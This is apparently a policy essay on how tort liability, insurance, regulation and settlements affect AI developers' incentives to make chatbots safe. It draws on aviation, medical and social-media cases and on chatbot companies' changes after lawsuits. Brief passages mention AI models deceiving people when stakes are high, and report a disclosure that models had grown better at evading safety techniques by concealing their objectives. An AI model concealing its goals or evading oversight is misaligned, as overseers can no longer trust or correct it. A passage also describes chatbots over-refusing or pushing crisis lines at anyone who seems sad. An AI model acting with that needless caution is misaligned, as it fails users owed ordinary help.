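Weil concedes that the scheme fails if catastrophes are likely to come without smaller warnings. He also accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might remove the warnings and leave the danger. A developer could train a model to stop deceiving people in small, noticeable ways without changing what would lead it to deceive them when the stakes were high. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one, so that developers gain most by fixing the shared cause. This is sensible in principle, but the jury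 would have to understand why the model misbehaved, and even its developer may not know.

### Racing against rivals

A developer that takes longer over safety may also lose sales to a competitor. Suppose that in the first table, spending $25 million instead of $10 million delays the launch and loses the developer $20 million in sales to a rival. Even if the developer pays for all the harm, the safer choice now costs it $80 million and the less safe one $70 million. A rival under the same law makes the same calculation, so both launch early. The safer choice would be cheaper only if damages exceeded 1.4 times the harm.

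*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the problem into three parts: developers' impatience, the danger they impose on everyone else, and competition between them. Ordinary damages address only the danger to others. The paper also summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk of a shared disaster is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms in this model to keep to a slower pace, because neither can tell how far ahead the other is.

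An experiment gives some support to the idea that rivalry affects choices about safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in a short race and varied the risk they themselves faced. Their choices about safety depended on what the opponent did, who was ahead and how the first round had gone. These findings came from exploratory analysis, and the game included neither harm to outsiders nor liability, so it can't be used to estimate how large damages would need to be to make developers act more safely.

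Competition can increase spending on safety. Tsoy models several firms, such as travel agencies, that build services on one company's language model. A firm whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it invests in safety before it bargains over fees. If $10 million of training would save its customers $16 million, but it can recover only $8 million of that in fees, it won't pay for the training.

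Making the supplier liable, as Megan Garcia sought to do in her claim against Google as a component supplier, does little to solve this in Tsoy's economic model. Firms pay less for an unsafe AI model when they bear the cost of accidents, and the supplier charges them more when it bears that cost. This weakens the economic case for component liability where the parties are well informed and bargain freely. The case remains stronger when the firm that built the app is too small to pay damages, or when the supplier's fee doesn't reflect the risk. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophes.

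### Liability or rules set in advance

In 1984, Shavell set out the main considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. Liability does better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because it lets the companies choose their precautions. Regulation does better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. He argued for using both, since neither works well in every situation.

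AI developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favours liability over regulation. Dickinson, who defends general-purpose law, adds that large technology companies tend to capture their regulators and that agencies are slow to update their rules. Weil argues that regulation can enforce known safety practices but gives nobody a reason to discover new ones, whereas a developer that must pay for every injury will look for them.

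The size of the possible harm favours regulation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that tort law should fill the gap until regulation is in place and support it afterwards. They point out that tort law develops slowly because most claims settle before judgment. Election interference and similar harms to society may give no individual a claim. A formal model by Chen and colleagues supports a similar division of roles. In the model, damages above the actual harm can help with ordinary accidents, partly by discouraging companies from giving AI too much autonomy, but regulatory limits can work better against extreme risks.

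Badly designed regulation can also reduce safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), where one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it, a weak minimum standard can lead them to invest less in safety than they would with no standard. Tsoy finds no such effect after adding competition and bargaining to a similar economic model, so the result may depend on the assumptions. In Tsoy's model, strict standards raise safety but cut profits, and might drive the supplier out of the market.

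*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government oversees, in exchange for protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This would set q in the first table to zero for misuse and rely on the certifier to require the right level of spending. It would help against disasters too large for developers to pay for, where q is low anyway, but it would remove an incentive that works for smaller harms.

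Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that prescriptive rules might be premature and that tort law was the better foundation. By 2026 he considered regulation urgent, because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and liability discourages developers from studying them. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to look for a harm or disclose it, and could make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent investigators. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, with outsiders checking that they do. This requirement would also make liability more effective, because a developer could no longer protect itself in court by choosing not to test.

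## Why the full cost of harm may not reach the developer

A developer may never pay for much of the harm its model does, because several things have to happen before an injury leads to a payment. Suppose 40 percent of a model's victims trace their injuries to it, a quarter of those victims sue, 60 percent of those who sue receive money, and the money covers 70 percent of their loss on average. The developer then pays for about 4 percent of the harm (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042). These numbers are invented, but none is extreme. In the earlier deterrence example, a developer that paid for less than a quarter of the harm spent nothing on safety.

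### Injuries that never become lawsuits

The record of what a chatbot wrote is usually in a private account. A family that cannot open a dead relative's account may never learn that he talked to a chatbot about dying. Someone who put off seeing a doctor because of a chatbot's advice may blame only himself.

Many victims who do make the connection won't find a lawyer. American injury lawyers usually take a share of the award and pay for experts up front. A third of a $30,000 award is $10,000, which is unlikely to cover an expert running thousands of test conversations. Lawyers therefore look for cases involving death or very serious injury. A flaw that costs 100,000 people $1,000 each does $100 million of harm but might not lead to a single individual suit, so developers have a stronger financial reason to prevent rare tragedies than common, modest harms. State attorneys general can bring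 some of the cases that private lawyers turn down because they don't need a badly injured client.

### Arbitration and liability clauses

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, the hearing is usually confidential, and the loser can rarely appeal. OpenAI's terms for US consumers have required arbitration unless the user opts out, and have limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or a year's fees. A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration. She said the company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100.

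Such clauses don't bind everyone. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and a murder victim who never used the chatbot never agreed to the clause. In California, a wrongful death claim belongs to the surviving family, so the dead user's agreement to arbitrate generally doesn't bind them. The clauses are therefore the biggest obstacle for living adult users, such as the people who say that ChatGPT made them delusional.

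Liability caps and disclaimers protect developers even less. Under Anthropic's terms for Claude.ai, users should not rely on its output "without independently confirming" that it is accurate, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. UK law, the site notes, does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In the US, the Restatement (Third) has a similar rule for injuries from new products, which gives developers another reason to argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, expect disclaimers to "fade into the background" once a case reaches a jury. A clause can still save the developer money if a victim decides not to sue because of it.

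### Settlements, damages and delay

When a developer settles a case confidentially, its rivals don't learn how much it paid, so they can't use the figure in their own planning. The *Garcia* settlement was confidential.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over pirated books. The amount became public because a judge has to approve class action settlements, so any rival could estimate what its own pirated books might cost. Nobody has published a comparable figure for an injury caused by a chatbot.

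Even a family that wins at trial may receive less than the full loss. California lets parents recover for lost companionship and financial support but not for their grief, and a wrongful death award does not pay for the years the child would have lived. By comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Punitive damages could make up the difference, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Florida usually caps them at three times the compensation.

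Delay reduces the cost further. A $10 million payment due in five years costs a company about $6.2 million today if it can earn 10 percent a year on its money. Rapid growth also makes the eventual bill easier to pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If revenue kept growing at that rate for a year, it would more than quadruple, and the same bill would take a much smaller share of it.

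### Lawsuits compared with the developers' resources

No court is known to have awarded damages for a chatbot's defective design, so the table uses other sums for comparison. The last column shows how long Anthropic would need to bring in each amount at its third-quarter rate of about $183 million a day.

| Sum | Amount | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Terri Soule's award against General Motors | $1.65 million | 13 minutes |
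| One death, at the value used in the earlier examples | $10 million | 79 minutes |
| Florida's maximum penalty against OpenAI, if the court counted 100,000 users | $1 billion | 5½ days |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 8 days |

Comparing these sums with revenue understates their effect, because most revenue goes to running the business. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the quarter, or about $1.8 billion in operating profit. The copyright settlement would have used up roughly four-fifths of that. A thousand deaths at $10 million each would cost more than five times that quarter's profit. A design flaw that produces hundreds of successful claims could change a large developer's budget, though a single family's award will not.

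Anthropic could pay damages. It held $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Kedrosky (2026) in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes the loss to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's shares rose in value. In November it sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so not all of its cash is available for damages.

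The other two large defendants are also rich. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025.

A developer's legal reserves may not show how much it expects to lose in lawsuits. Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit only when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. A case with neither a ruling on the merits nor a trial date will often fail both conditions.

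### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first describe its risks in a filing called an S-1. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that a severe AI incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also warned that delaying a model for more safety testing could weaken its competitive position. Investors therefore know that they could lose money from both unsafe models and careful testing.

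Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, such as those of a business customer that gets sued. Depending on which claims they cover, these promises could shift back to Anthropic some costs that its customers would otherwise bear.

Even when the company pays, the people who control it may feel little financial pressure. At most companies, shareholders who lose money on lawsuits can vote to replace the directors. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the co-founders' holding company has 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, and a trust can choose a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so while they may well insist on safer models, they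 are unlikely to do so because the share price fell.

### Insurance

Insurance could weaken or strengthen deterrence, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose retraining a model would cost its developer $10 million and reduce the claims its insurer expects to pay by $15 million. If the insurer can verify the improvement and lowers the premium by $15 million, the developer gains $5 million by retraining. If the insurer can't verify the improvement, the premium stays the same and the developer loses $10 million. A large deductible would preserve some of the incentive to retrain because the developer would pay the first part of each claim itself.

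Insurers don't yet have much information to set such premiums. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, points to the lack of loss history and the danger of many identical claims arriving at once. His example is a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices. A flaw in a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could be much worse for an insurer.

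Until recently, ordinary business policies mostly covered AI losses because they did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly to include text, images, audio, video and code.

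Those three words will probably cause disputes. If a bakery uses a chatbot to write its allergy labels and a customer falls ill, the insurer could blame the chatbot while the bakery blames the employee who didn't check the label.

It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes exclusions spreading through general liability and professional policies. But in September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a divided market with no clear standard, in which many policies still did not mention AI. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it, but she has a commercial interest in that conclusion because her company sells insurers evidence about AI risks.

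A few specialists sell AI cover. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This is close to insurance that could reward better design, because somebody tests the model before insuring it. But accuracy on a business task is much easier to measure than the chance that a chatbot will encourage a user's delusion.

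The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

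Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats the insurers' withdrawal as a problem that government policy should fix. The withdrawal has mixed effects on deterrence. A rich developer without insurance pays for its own lawsuits, which gives it more reason to avoid them. A start-up without insurance may go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing. Business customers that lose cover may also demand stronger indemnities from the developer, which would move costs back to it.

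### Developers that release their weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, another company can remove the safety training and put the result in an app. The original developer may not know the app exists, and it can't recall the copies or force their owners to install an update. It can argue that somebody else made the product dangerous, and a victim would have to argue in response that such changes were foreseeable. If the developer gave the weights away, it can also argue that it never sold a product commercially.

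A foreign developer may not have to pay anything. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey hurt his hand in a metal-shearing machine that a British company had made and an American distributor had sold. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the British company because it had not directed its business at the state. A Chinese developer that posts weights on a public website could make the same argument. Even a family that won in a US court might have trouble collecting the money in China.

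The victim can still sue the American company that runs the app, and some states hold a seller liable for a defect when the manufacturer is outside the court's jurisdiction. That liability could lead the company to improve the model itself, because a company that has the weights can train its own copy to behave better, while one that rents access to a closed model cannot. But it might not have the skill or the money to do so, and it would improve only its own copy.

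If only OpenAI and Anthropic faced strict liability, some users might also switch to models whose developers nobody can sue. Users who want fewer safeguards would be among the most likely to switch.

### Whether liability rewards testing

Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages testing, but testing also saves money when it reveals a danger that is still cheap to fix. Ulmer and colleagues, lawyers at BakerHostetler, share his view of how plaintiffs will use test results. They expect plaintiffs to tell jurors that the company knew people would trust the system and chose "speed to market over safety".

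In their complaints, Garcia and the Raines used the companies' own research and test results as evidence against the companies. A lawyer who read those complaints might advise a developer to test less, or at least to record less of what it finds.

But a developer that doesn't test also faces legal risks. Failing to look for an obvious danger can be negligent, and a duty to warn can cover risks that the company should have discovered. In California, a developer that hasn't tested may also lack the evidence it needs to justify its design. A company that knew of a serious danger and ignored it is at particular risk of punitive damages.

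The incentive to test therefore depends on what the developer expects to do with the results. Suppose a test for a certain flaw costs $1 million and the model has a 20 percent chance of having that flaw. If the flaw is there, the developer will pay $10 million in damages if it doesn't know about it, or $30 million if it knows and does nothing. Without the test, its expected cost is $2 million.

If the flaw would cost $2 million to fix, the expected cost of testing and fixing is $1.4 million, so the developer tests. If the fix would cost $20 million, the expected cost rises to $5 million and the developer is better off not testing. The test would still be worthwhile for society if the flaw would do $40 million of harm, because the expected harm of $8 million exceeds the $5 million expected cost. With these numbers, the developer tests only when it expects the fix itself to cost less than $5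 million.

Liability may therefore encourage developers to look for problems that a filter or a warning would solve, and discourage them from looking for problems that would require retraining the model. Sycophancy and deception are more likely to require retraining.

Developers can also try to test their models without creating evidence that plaintiffs could use. If a company's lawyers commission a test to give legal advice, the company may be able to withhold the report under attorney-client privilege, although the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. The engineers who could fix the model may then receive the results late or in a vague summary.

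So far the threat of discovery has not stopped the large developers from disclosing safety problems. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their agents' misbehaviour in 2026, even though OpenAI already faced more than a dozen injury suits. In its S-1, Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A future plaintiff could quote that disclosure to show that Anthropic foresaw the danger.

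Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose it anyway, because investors can sue a company that hides important risks from them. Securities law therefore somewhat reduces a public company's temptation to stay ignorant of risks, but only risks large enough to matter to investors. These disclosures are only weak evidence that liability doesn't discourage testing, because outsiders can't see the tests a company decided not to run.

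## What liability did to safety in other industries

Economists can't calculate from theory how much safer companies become when injured people can sue them, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody has for chatbots. They have tried to measure the effect in older industries, mostly by studying places where the law or the threat of lawsuits changed suddenly.

### Small aircraft

In 1994 Congress barred most product liability claims against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. Manufacturers had been facing suits over planes they had sold decades earlier. The limit applied immediately to about two-thirds of the small planes in the US, and to each younger plane when it turned 18.

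Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to study accidents between 1982 and 2003 in a sample of 20,000 aircraft. They compared planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the law, adjusting for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. Once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, a plane's annual chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed almost the same drop. The drop disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, which suggests that the law caused it. The final version of the paper puts the drop at 13.6 percent, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution.

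The fall in accidents reflects only changes in how owners and pilots behaved, because manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could no longer change them. The study therefore can't show that liability makes products more dangerous. After the law, owners and pilots retired planes sooner, flew much less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the accident. Some of the evidence is weak. The figures on night flying cover only two years after the law, and a narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes found a similar drop in accidents that was not statistically significant.

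A business that uses an AI agent is in much the same position as a pilot. It decides what the agent can access and whether anyone checks the work, and it may check less if it expects the developer to pay for mistakes. This incentive hardly applies to a suicidal teenager, who isn't thinking about what his parents could recover in court.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability backfired in a different way, by discouraging people from buying new planes. They attribute a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes to a 775 percent rise in manufacturers' liability expenses between 1976 and 1986. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to home-built planes, which crash more often. Recession and a good supply of second-hand planes probably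 hurt sales in those years too, so liability may not explain the whole decline.

Chatbot developers can replace a model for all of their users at once, so they won't have an ageing fleet. The home-built planes are a closer parallel, because users put off by expensive or restrictive chatbots can turn to models with published weights.

### Research spending and suppliers

The aircraft studies provide little evidence on whether liability leads companies to design better products. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined this question more directly by comparing research spending, relative to sales, at US manufacturing firms with different liability costs. Higher liability costs went with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average firm, liability raised research spending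 by about 15 percent.

The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes. This fits with companies responding to design defect claims, since improving a manufacturing process does not fix a bad design. But Viscusi and Moore compared firms with one another and had no sudden change in the law to study, so other differences between the firms may explain the result. A larger research budget also does not necessarily make products safer.

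In late 2009 the press reported that hospitals had given patients far too much radiation in CT scans. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) found that device makers then patented more ways of reducing radiation and brought more new products to market. Supporters of liability would hope for this response, but the paper attributes it to public alarm rather than to damages.

Liability had the opposite effect in medical implants. Around 1990, many patients' jaw implants failed. The small company that made them went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont and other large chemical companies then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, a market that brought them very little money. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared inventions before and after this change and found a large fall in innovation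 in implants but no significant fall in patents for the polymers themselves. The suppliers kept inventing for their other customers, while the implant makers lost their materials. Congress gave suppliers special protection from liability in 1998.

Patents measure invention, not safety, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have hurt people. Even so, the result points to a risk of component liability for AI models, the theory that Megan Garcia used against Google. A large developer might earn very little from a start-up that builds a mental health app on its model. If one lawsuit could cost more than all such customers bring in, it makes sense for the developer to refuse to serve them, which it can do without improving the model.

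Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) examines how leading medical device firms responded to actual lawsuits, rather than to the threat of being sued. Firms introduced fewer new products in the categories where lawsuits occurred, including firms that had not been sued. They did not introduce fewer products in other categories or patent less. Lawsuits against one AI developer may therefore affect its rivals too, perhaps leading them to hold back the kind of product involved, such as companion chatbots for teenagers, while continuing their research.

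### Hospitals

Medicine is the best place to see how weaker liability affects injuries, because many US states have capped the damages that patients can win. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2006. It compared trends in harmful hospital events that good care can often prevent, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery, with trends in states that had not changed their rules. Safety gradually got worse in the states with caps. However, hospitals compile these counts from their own records, and five states is a small number.

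Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no such decline after caps on damages, but they did find signs that care improved where courts began to hold local doctors to a higher, national standard. If they are right, the standard a court sets can matter more than the size of the award. A ruling that a careful developer tests its model on long conversations might improve safety more than a large verdict with no explanation.

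Liability can also lead to precautions that help nobody. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease. In states that passed laws directly limiting malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the earlier care apparently did more to protect doctors from lawsuits than to help patients.

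A developer whose chatbot gives a crisis line number to everyone who mentions feeling sad is acting like a doctor who orders tests patients don't need to avoid being sued. Giving the number costs the developer almost nothing, unlike an unnecessary heart scan, so the developer has even less reason to hold back. The developer may also never hear from the users this puts off, whereas a doctor sees the patient and may notice that the extra test is pointless.

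### The social media verdicts

The closest recent comparison is social media, where plaintiffs also say that companies designed their products to hold young people's attention. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms, and the state won $375 million in civil penalties.

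Neither sum is large for Meta, whose revenue in 2024 was more than $160 billion. At that rate, it takes in $6 million in under 20 minutes and $375 million in less than a day. But the Los Angeles case was a test for thousands of others. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion.

Meta has asked for the Los Angeles verdict to be thrown out, and in August it lost its early appeal over Section 230 in the federal cases. Eight days later, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. They sought changes to the platforms and roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

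The day before the settlement, the states' lawyers questioned an Instagram design director about a 2023 slide on how to respond to regulation. The slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine," according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The director said he didn't remember writing it.

Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. The states had sued over deception, unfair trade practices and children's privacy, not design defects.

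School districts have done less well. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four districts in different states, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Meta had settled with a Kentucky district in a federal case in May, leaving about 1,200 other districts still suing. If the districts lose, the companies won't pay for what schools spend on students' mental health because of social media.

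### What Meta agreed to change

The table lists the settlement's main terms for users under 18, from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The row on interruptions comes from IAPP's *A view from DC*, which adds that most state laws on the subject don't go that far.

| Feature | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Limit it to two hours by default, unless a parent lifts the limit |
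| Night use | Block the apps from midnight to 6am by default, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Block them by default from 10pm to 7am and during school hours |
| Long sessions | Interrupt with a full screen after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling |
| Likes | Hide the numbers |
| Photo filters | Ban those that imitate cosmetic surgery |
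| Feed | Offer a version that is not personalised |
| Reports of harmful content | Answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports within six hours |
| Age | Detect users under 18, and remove those under 13 |

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, and its obligations expire after ten years.

Nearly all of these terms are controls around the product. The part of Instagram that most resembles a language model is the algorithm that learns what will keep each person scrolling, and Meta may keep using it for every teenager who doesn't choose the other feed. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes this criticism and argues that a design that holds young people's attention is the business model "working as intended". New Mexico's attorney general objects instead that the settlement leaves out protections his state won at trial,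 according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

The controls are still more than a warning label. A two-hour limit reduces the time Meta can sell to advertisers, and the limit stays in place unless parents remove it. Some of the terms also revive ideas that Meta had tried and dropped. It had tested hiding likes for everyone but made this optional in 2021. It had also banned cosmetic surgery filters for a time, and the states alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, overruled staff who wanted to keep the ban. In both cases Meta already knew about the safer design but lacked a reason to accept its cost.

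Meta made some changes before any verdict. In September 2024, almost a year after the states sued, it began moving teenagers to Instagram "Teen Accounts". These were private by default, restricted who could message teenagers, reminded them to leave after an hour and silenced notifications overnight. The settlement replaced the reminder with a time limit and the silenced notifications with an overnight block. The lawsuits probably encouraged the earlier changes, but Congress and several states were also considering new laws at the time, so it is hard to tell how much influence each had.

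The March verdicts can't have started the negotiations either, because the settlement talks lasted more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), a court filing. The verdicts may have made Meta more willing to finish the talks. In Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credits the deal to the evidence coming out at the trial and a pending California bill, and considers it proof that "the prospect of paying real money works".

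He may be right, but the money Meta is certain to pay is less than $13 billion over ten years, and each year's share is under 1 percent of its 2024 revenue. Meta more likely feared the $200 billion claim and the thousands of families whose cases would come after the states'.

Meta also worried about its rivals. It will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks, and each pay a similar sum. If rivals accept such terms, the daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. A chatbot developer will also want its rivals to face similar limits, since a teenager who reaches a time limit on ChatGPT can open another chatbot in seconds.

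Calvert reports that critics of the settlement say a legislature could not have imposed some of its terms without violating the First Amendment. That makes settlements useful to a state that wants design changes quickly. But lawyers negotiated these rules for millions of teenagers in private, and no court decided whether the state could have demanded them.

### How far the comparison carries

Instagram still had likes, notifications and an endless feed when the states settled their lawsuit nearly three years after filing it, so they could write terms about those features. A chatbot developer may replace its model several times in that period, and an agreement about the old model's faults would be of little use. The term requiring Meta to answer 90 percent of reports within six hours suggests a better approach, because it sets a result and leaves the method to the company. A chatbot settlement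 could set maximum rates for over-refusal and for dangerous replies in long test conversations, and have an auditor test each new model. Unlike a time limit, this would give the developer a reason to train the model differently.

It will also be harder to find out whether liability has worked for AI models. Helland and Tabarrok could count accidents because the US government registers every plane and records crashes. Nobody keeps a register of people whom chatbots have harmed. The harm may appear only as a small rise in suicides or psychosis among hundreds of millions of people who mostly use chatbots for ordinary things and benefit from them. Suicide and psychosis also have many other causes, so if a better model prevented 50 deaths a year, national statistics probably wouldn't show it.

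The evidence in individual chatbot cases, however, is much better than in aviation or social media. After a plane crash, investigators have to reconstruct what the pilot did, and a plaintiff suing Meta has to explain how thousands of hours of other people's posts affected her. A chatbot's logs can contain every word that the user and the model wrote, with the time of each message. This makes it easier for a family to show what the model did, though not what would have happened without it, so the developer may have to pay for a larger share of the harm than Meta has. The developer's engineers can also search the logs for bad replies and use them to retrain the model. Meta's engineers had no equivalent, because a teenager who scrolls until three in the morning may not have seen any post that anyone would remove.

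## What AI companies changed after being sued

Character.AI and OpenAI have added many protections since families began suing them. Most are controls around the model, such as alerts and age checks, but both companies have also changed the models themselves. The table lists the main changes and what happened shortly before each one.

| Date | Change | Kind | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
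| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a crisis-line pop-up and stricter filtering for minors | Control | Megan Garcia's suit |
| December 2024 | Character.AI gives teenagers a separate model | Model | Press investigations and another suit |
| August 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT | Model | The sycophantic April update; the *Garcia* ruling in May |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls and tests routing of sensitive conversations | Control | *Raine* suit, federal inquiry, Senate hearing |
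| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 to respond better to distress | Model | The same |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Control | More suits, the federal inquiry, a Senate bill |
| December 2025 | OpenAI writes behaviour rules for teenage users | Model | Seven more suits; a letter from 42 attorneys general |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | Control | The same |
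| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Model | A judge coordinated twelve suits, days after OpenAI announced the removal |
| May 2026 | OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact | Control | The Tumbler Ridge shooting in February |
| July 2026 | OpenAI alerts parents when it bans a teenager for violent activity | Control | Suits over that shooting; Florida's suit |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Mostly control | Florida's suit; student protests |

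### Character.AI

Character.AI announced its first measures in October 2024, as Garcia's suit became public. The app would show a pop-up pointing to a crisis line if it detected words related to suicide or self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company probably started building this before it saw her complaint, since it could hardly have done so in a day.

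In December, Character.AI gave teenagers a separate language model, which it hoped to guide away from certain replies. Plaintiffs in a new lawsuit had just asked a judge to shut the platform down until the company dealt with its dangers, CBS News reported. The new lawsuit may have hurried the launch, but the idea came earlier. The company had already promised the separate model after Futurism published stories about characters on the app that invited users to discuss suicide or played paedophiles. Users reported their own ages, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult would get the adult model.

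On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat with its characters for everyone under 18. It immediately limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, with a full ban from 25 November, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. About 10 percent of its 20 million users were under 18, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, so roughly two million people lost the app's main feature.

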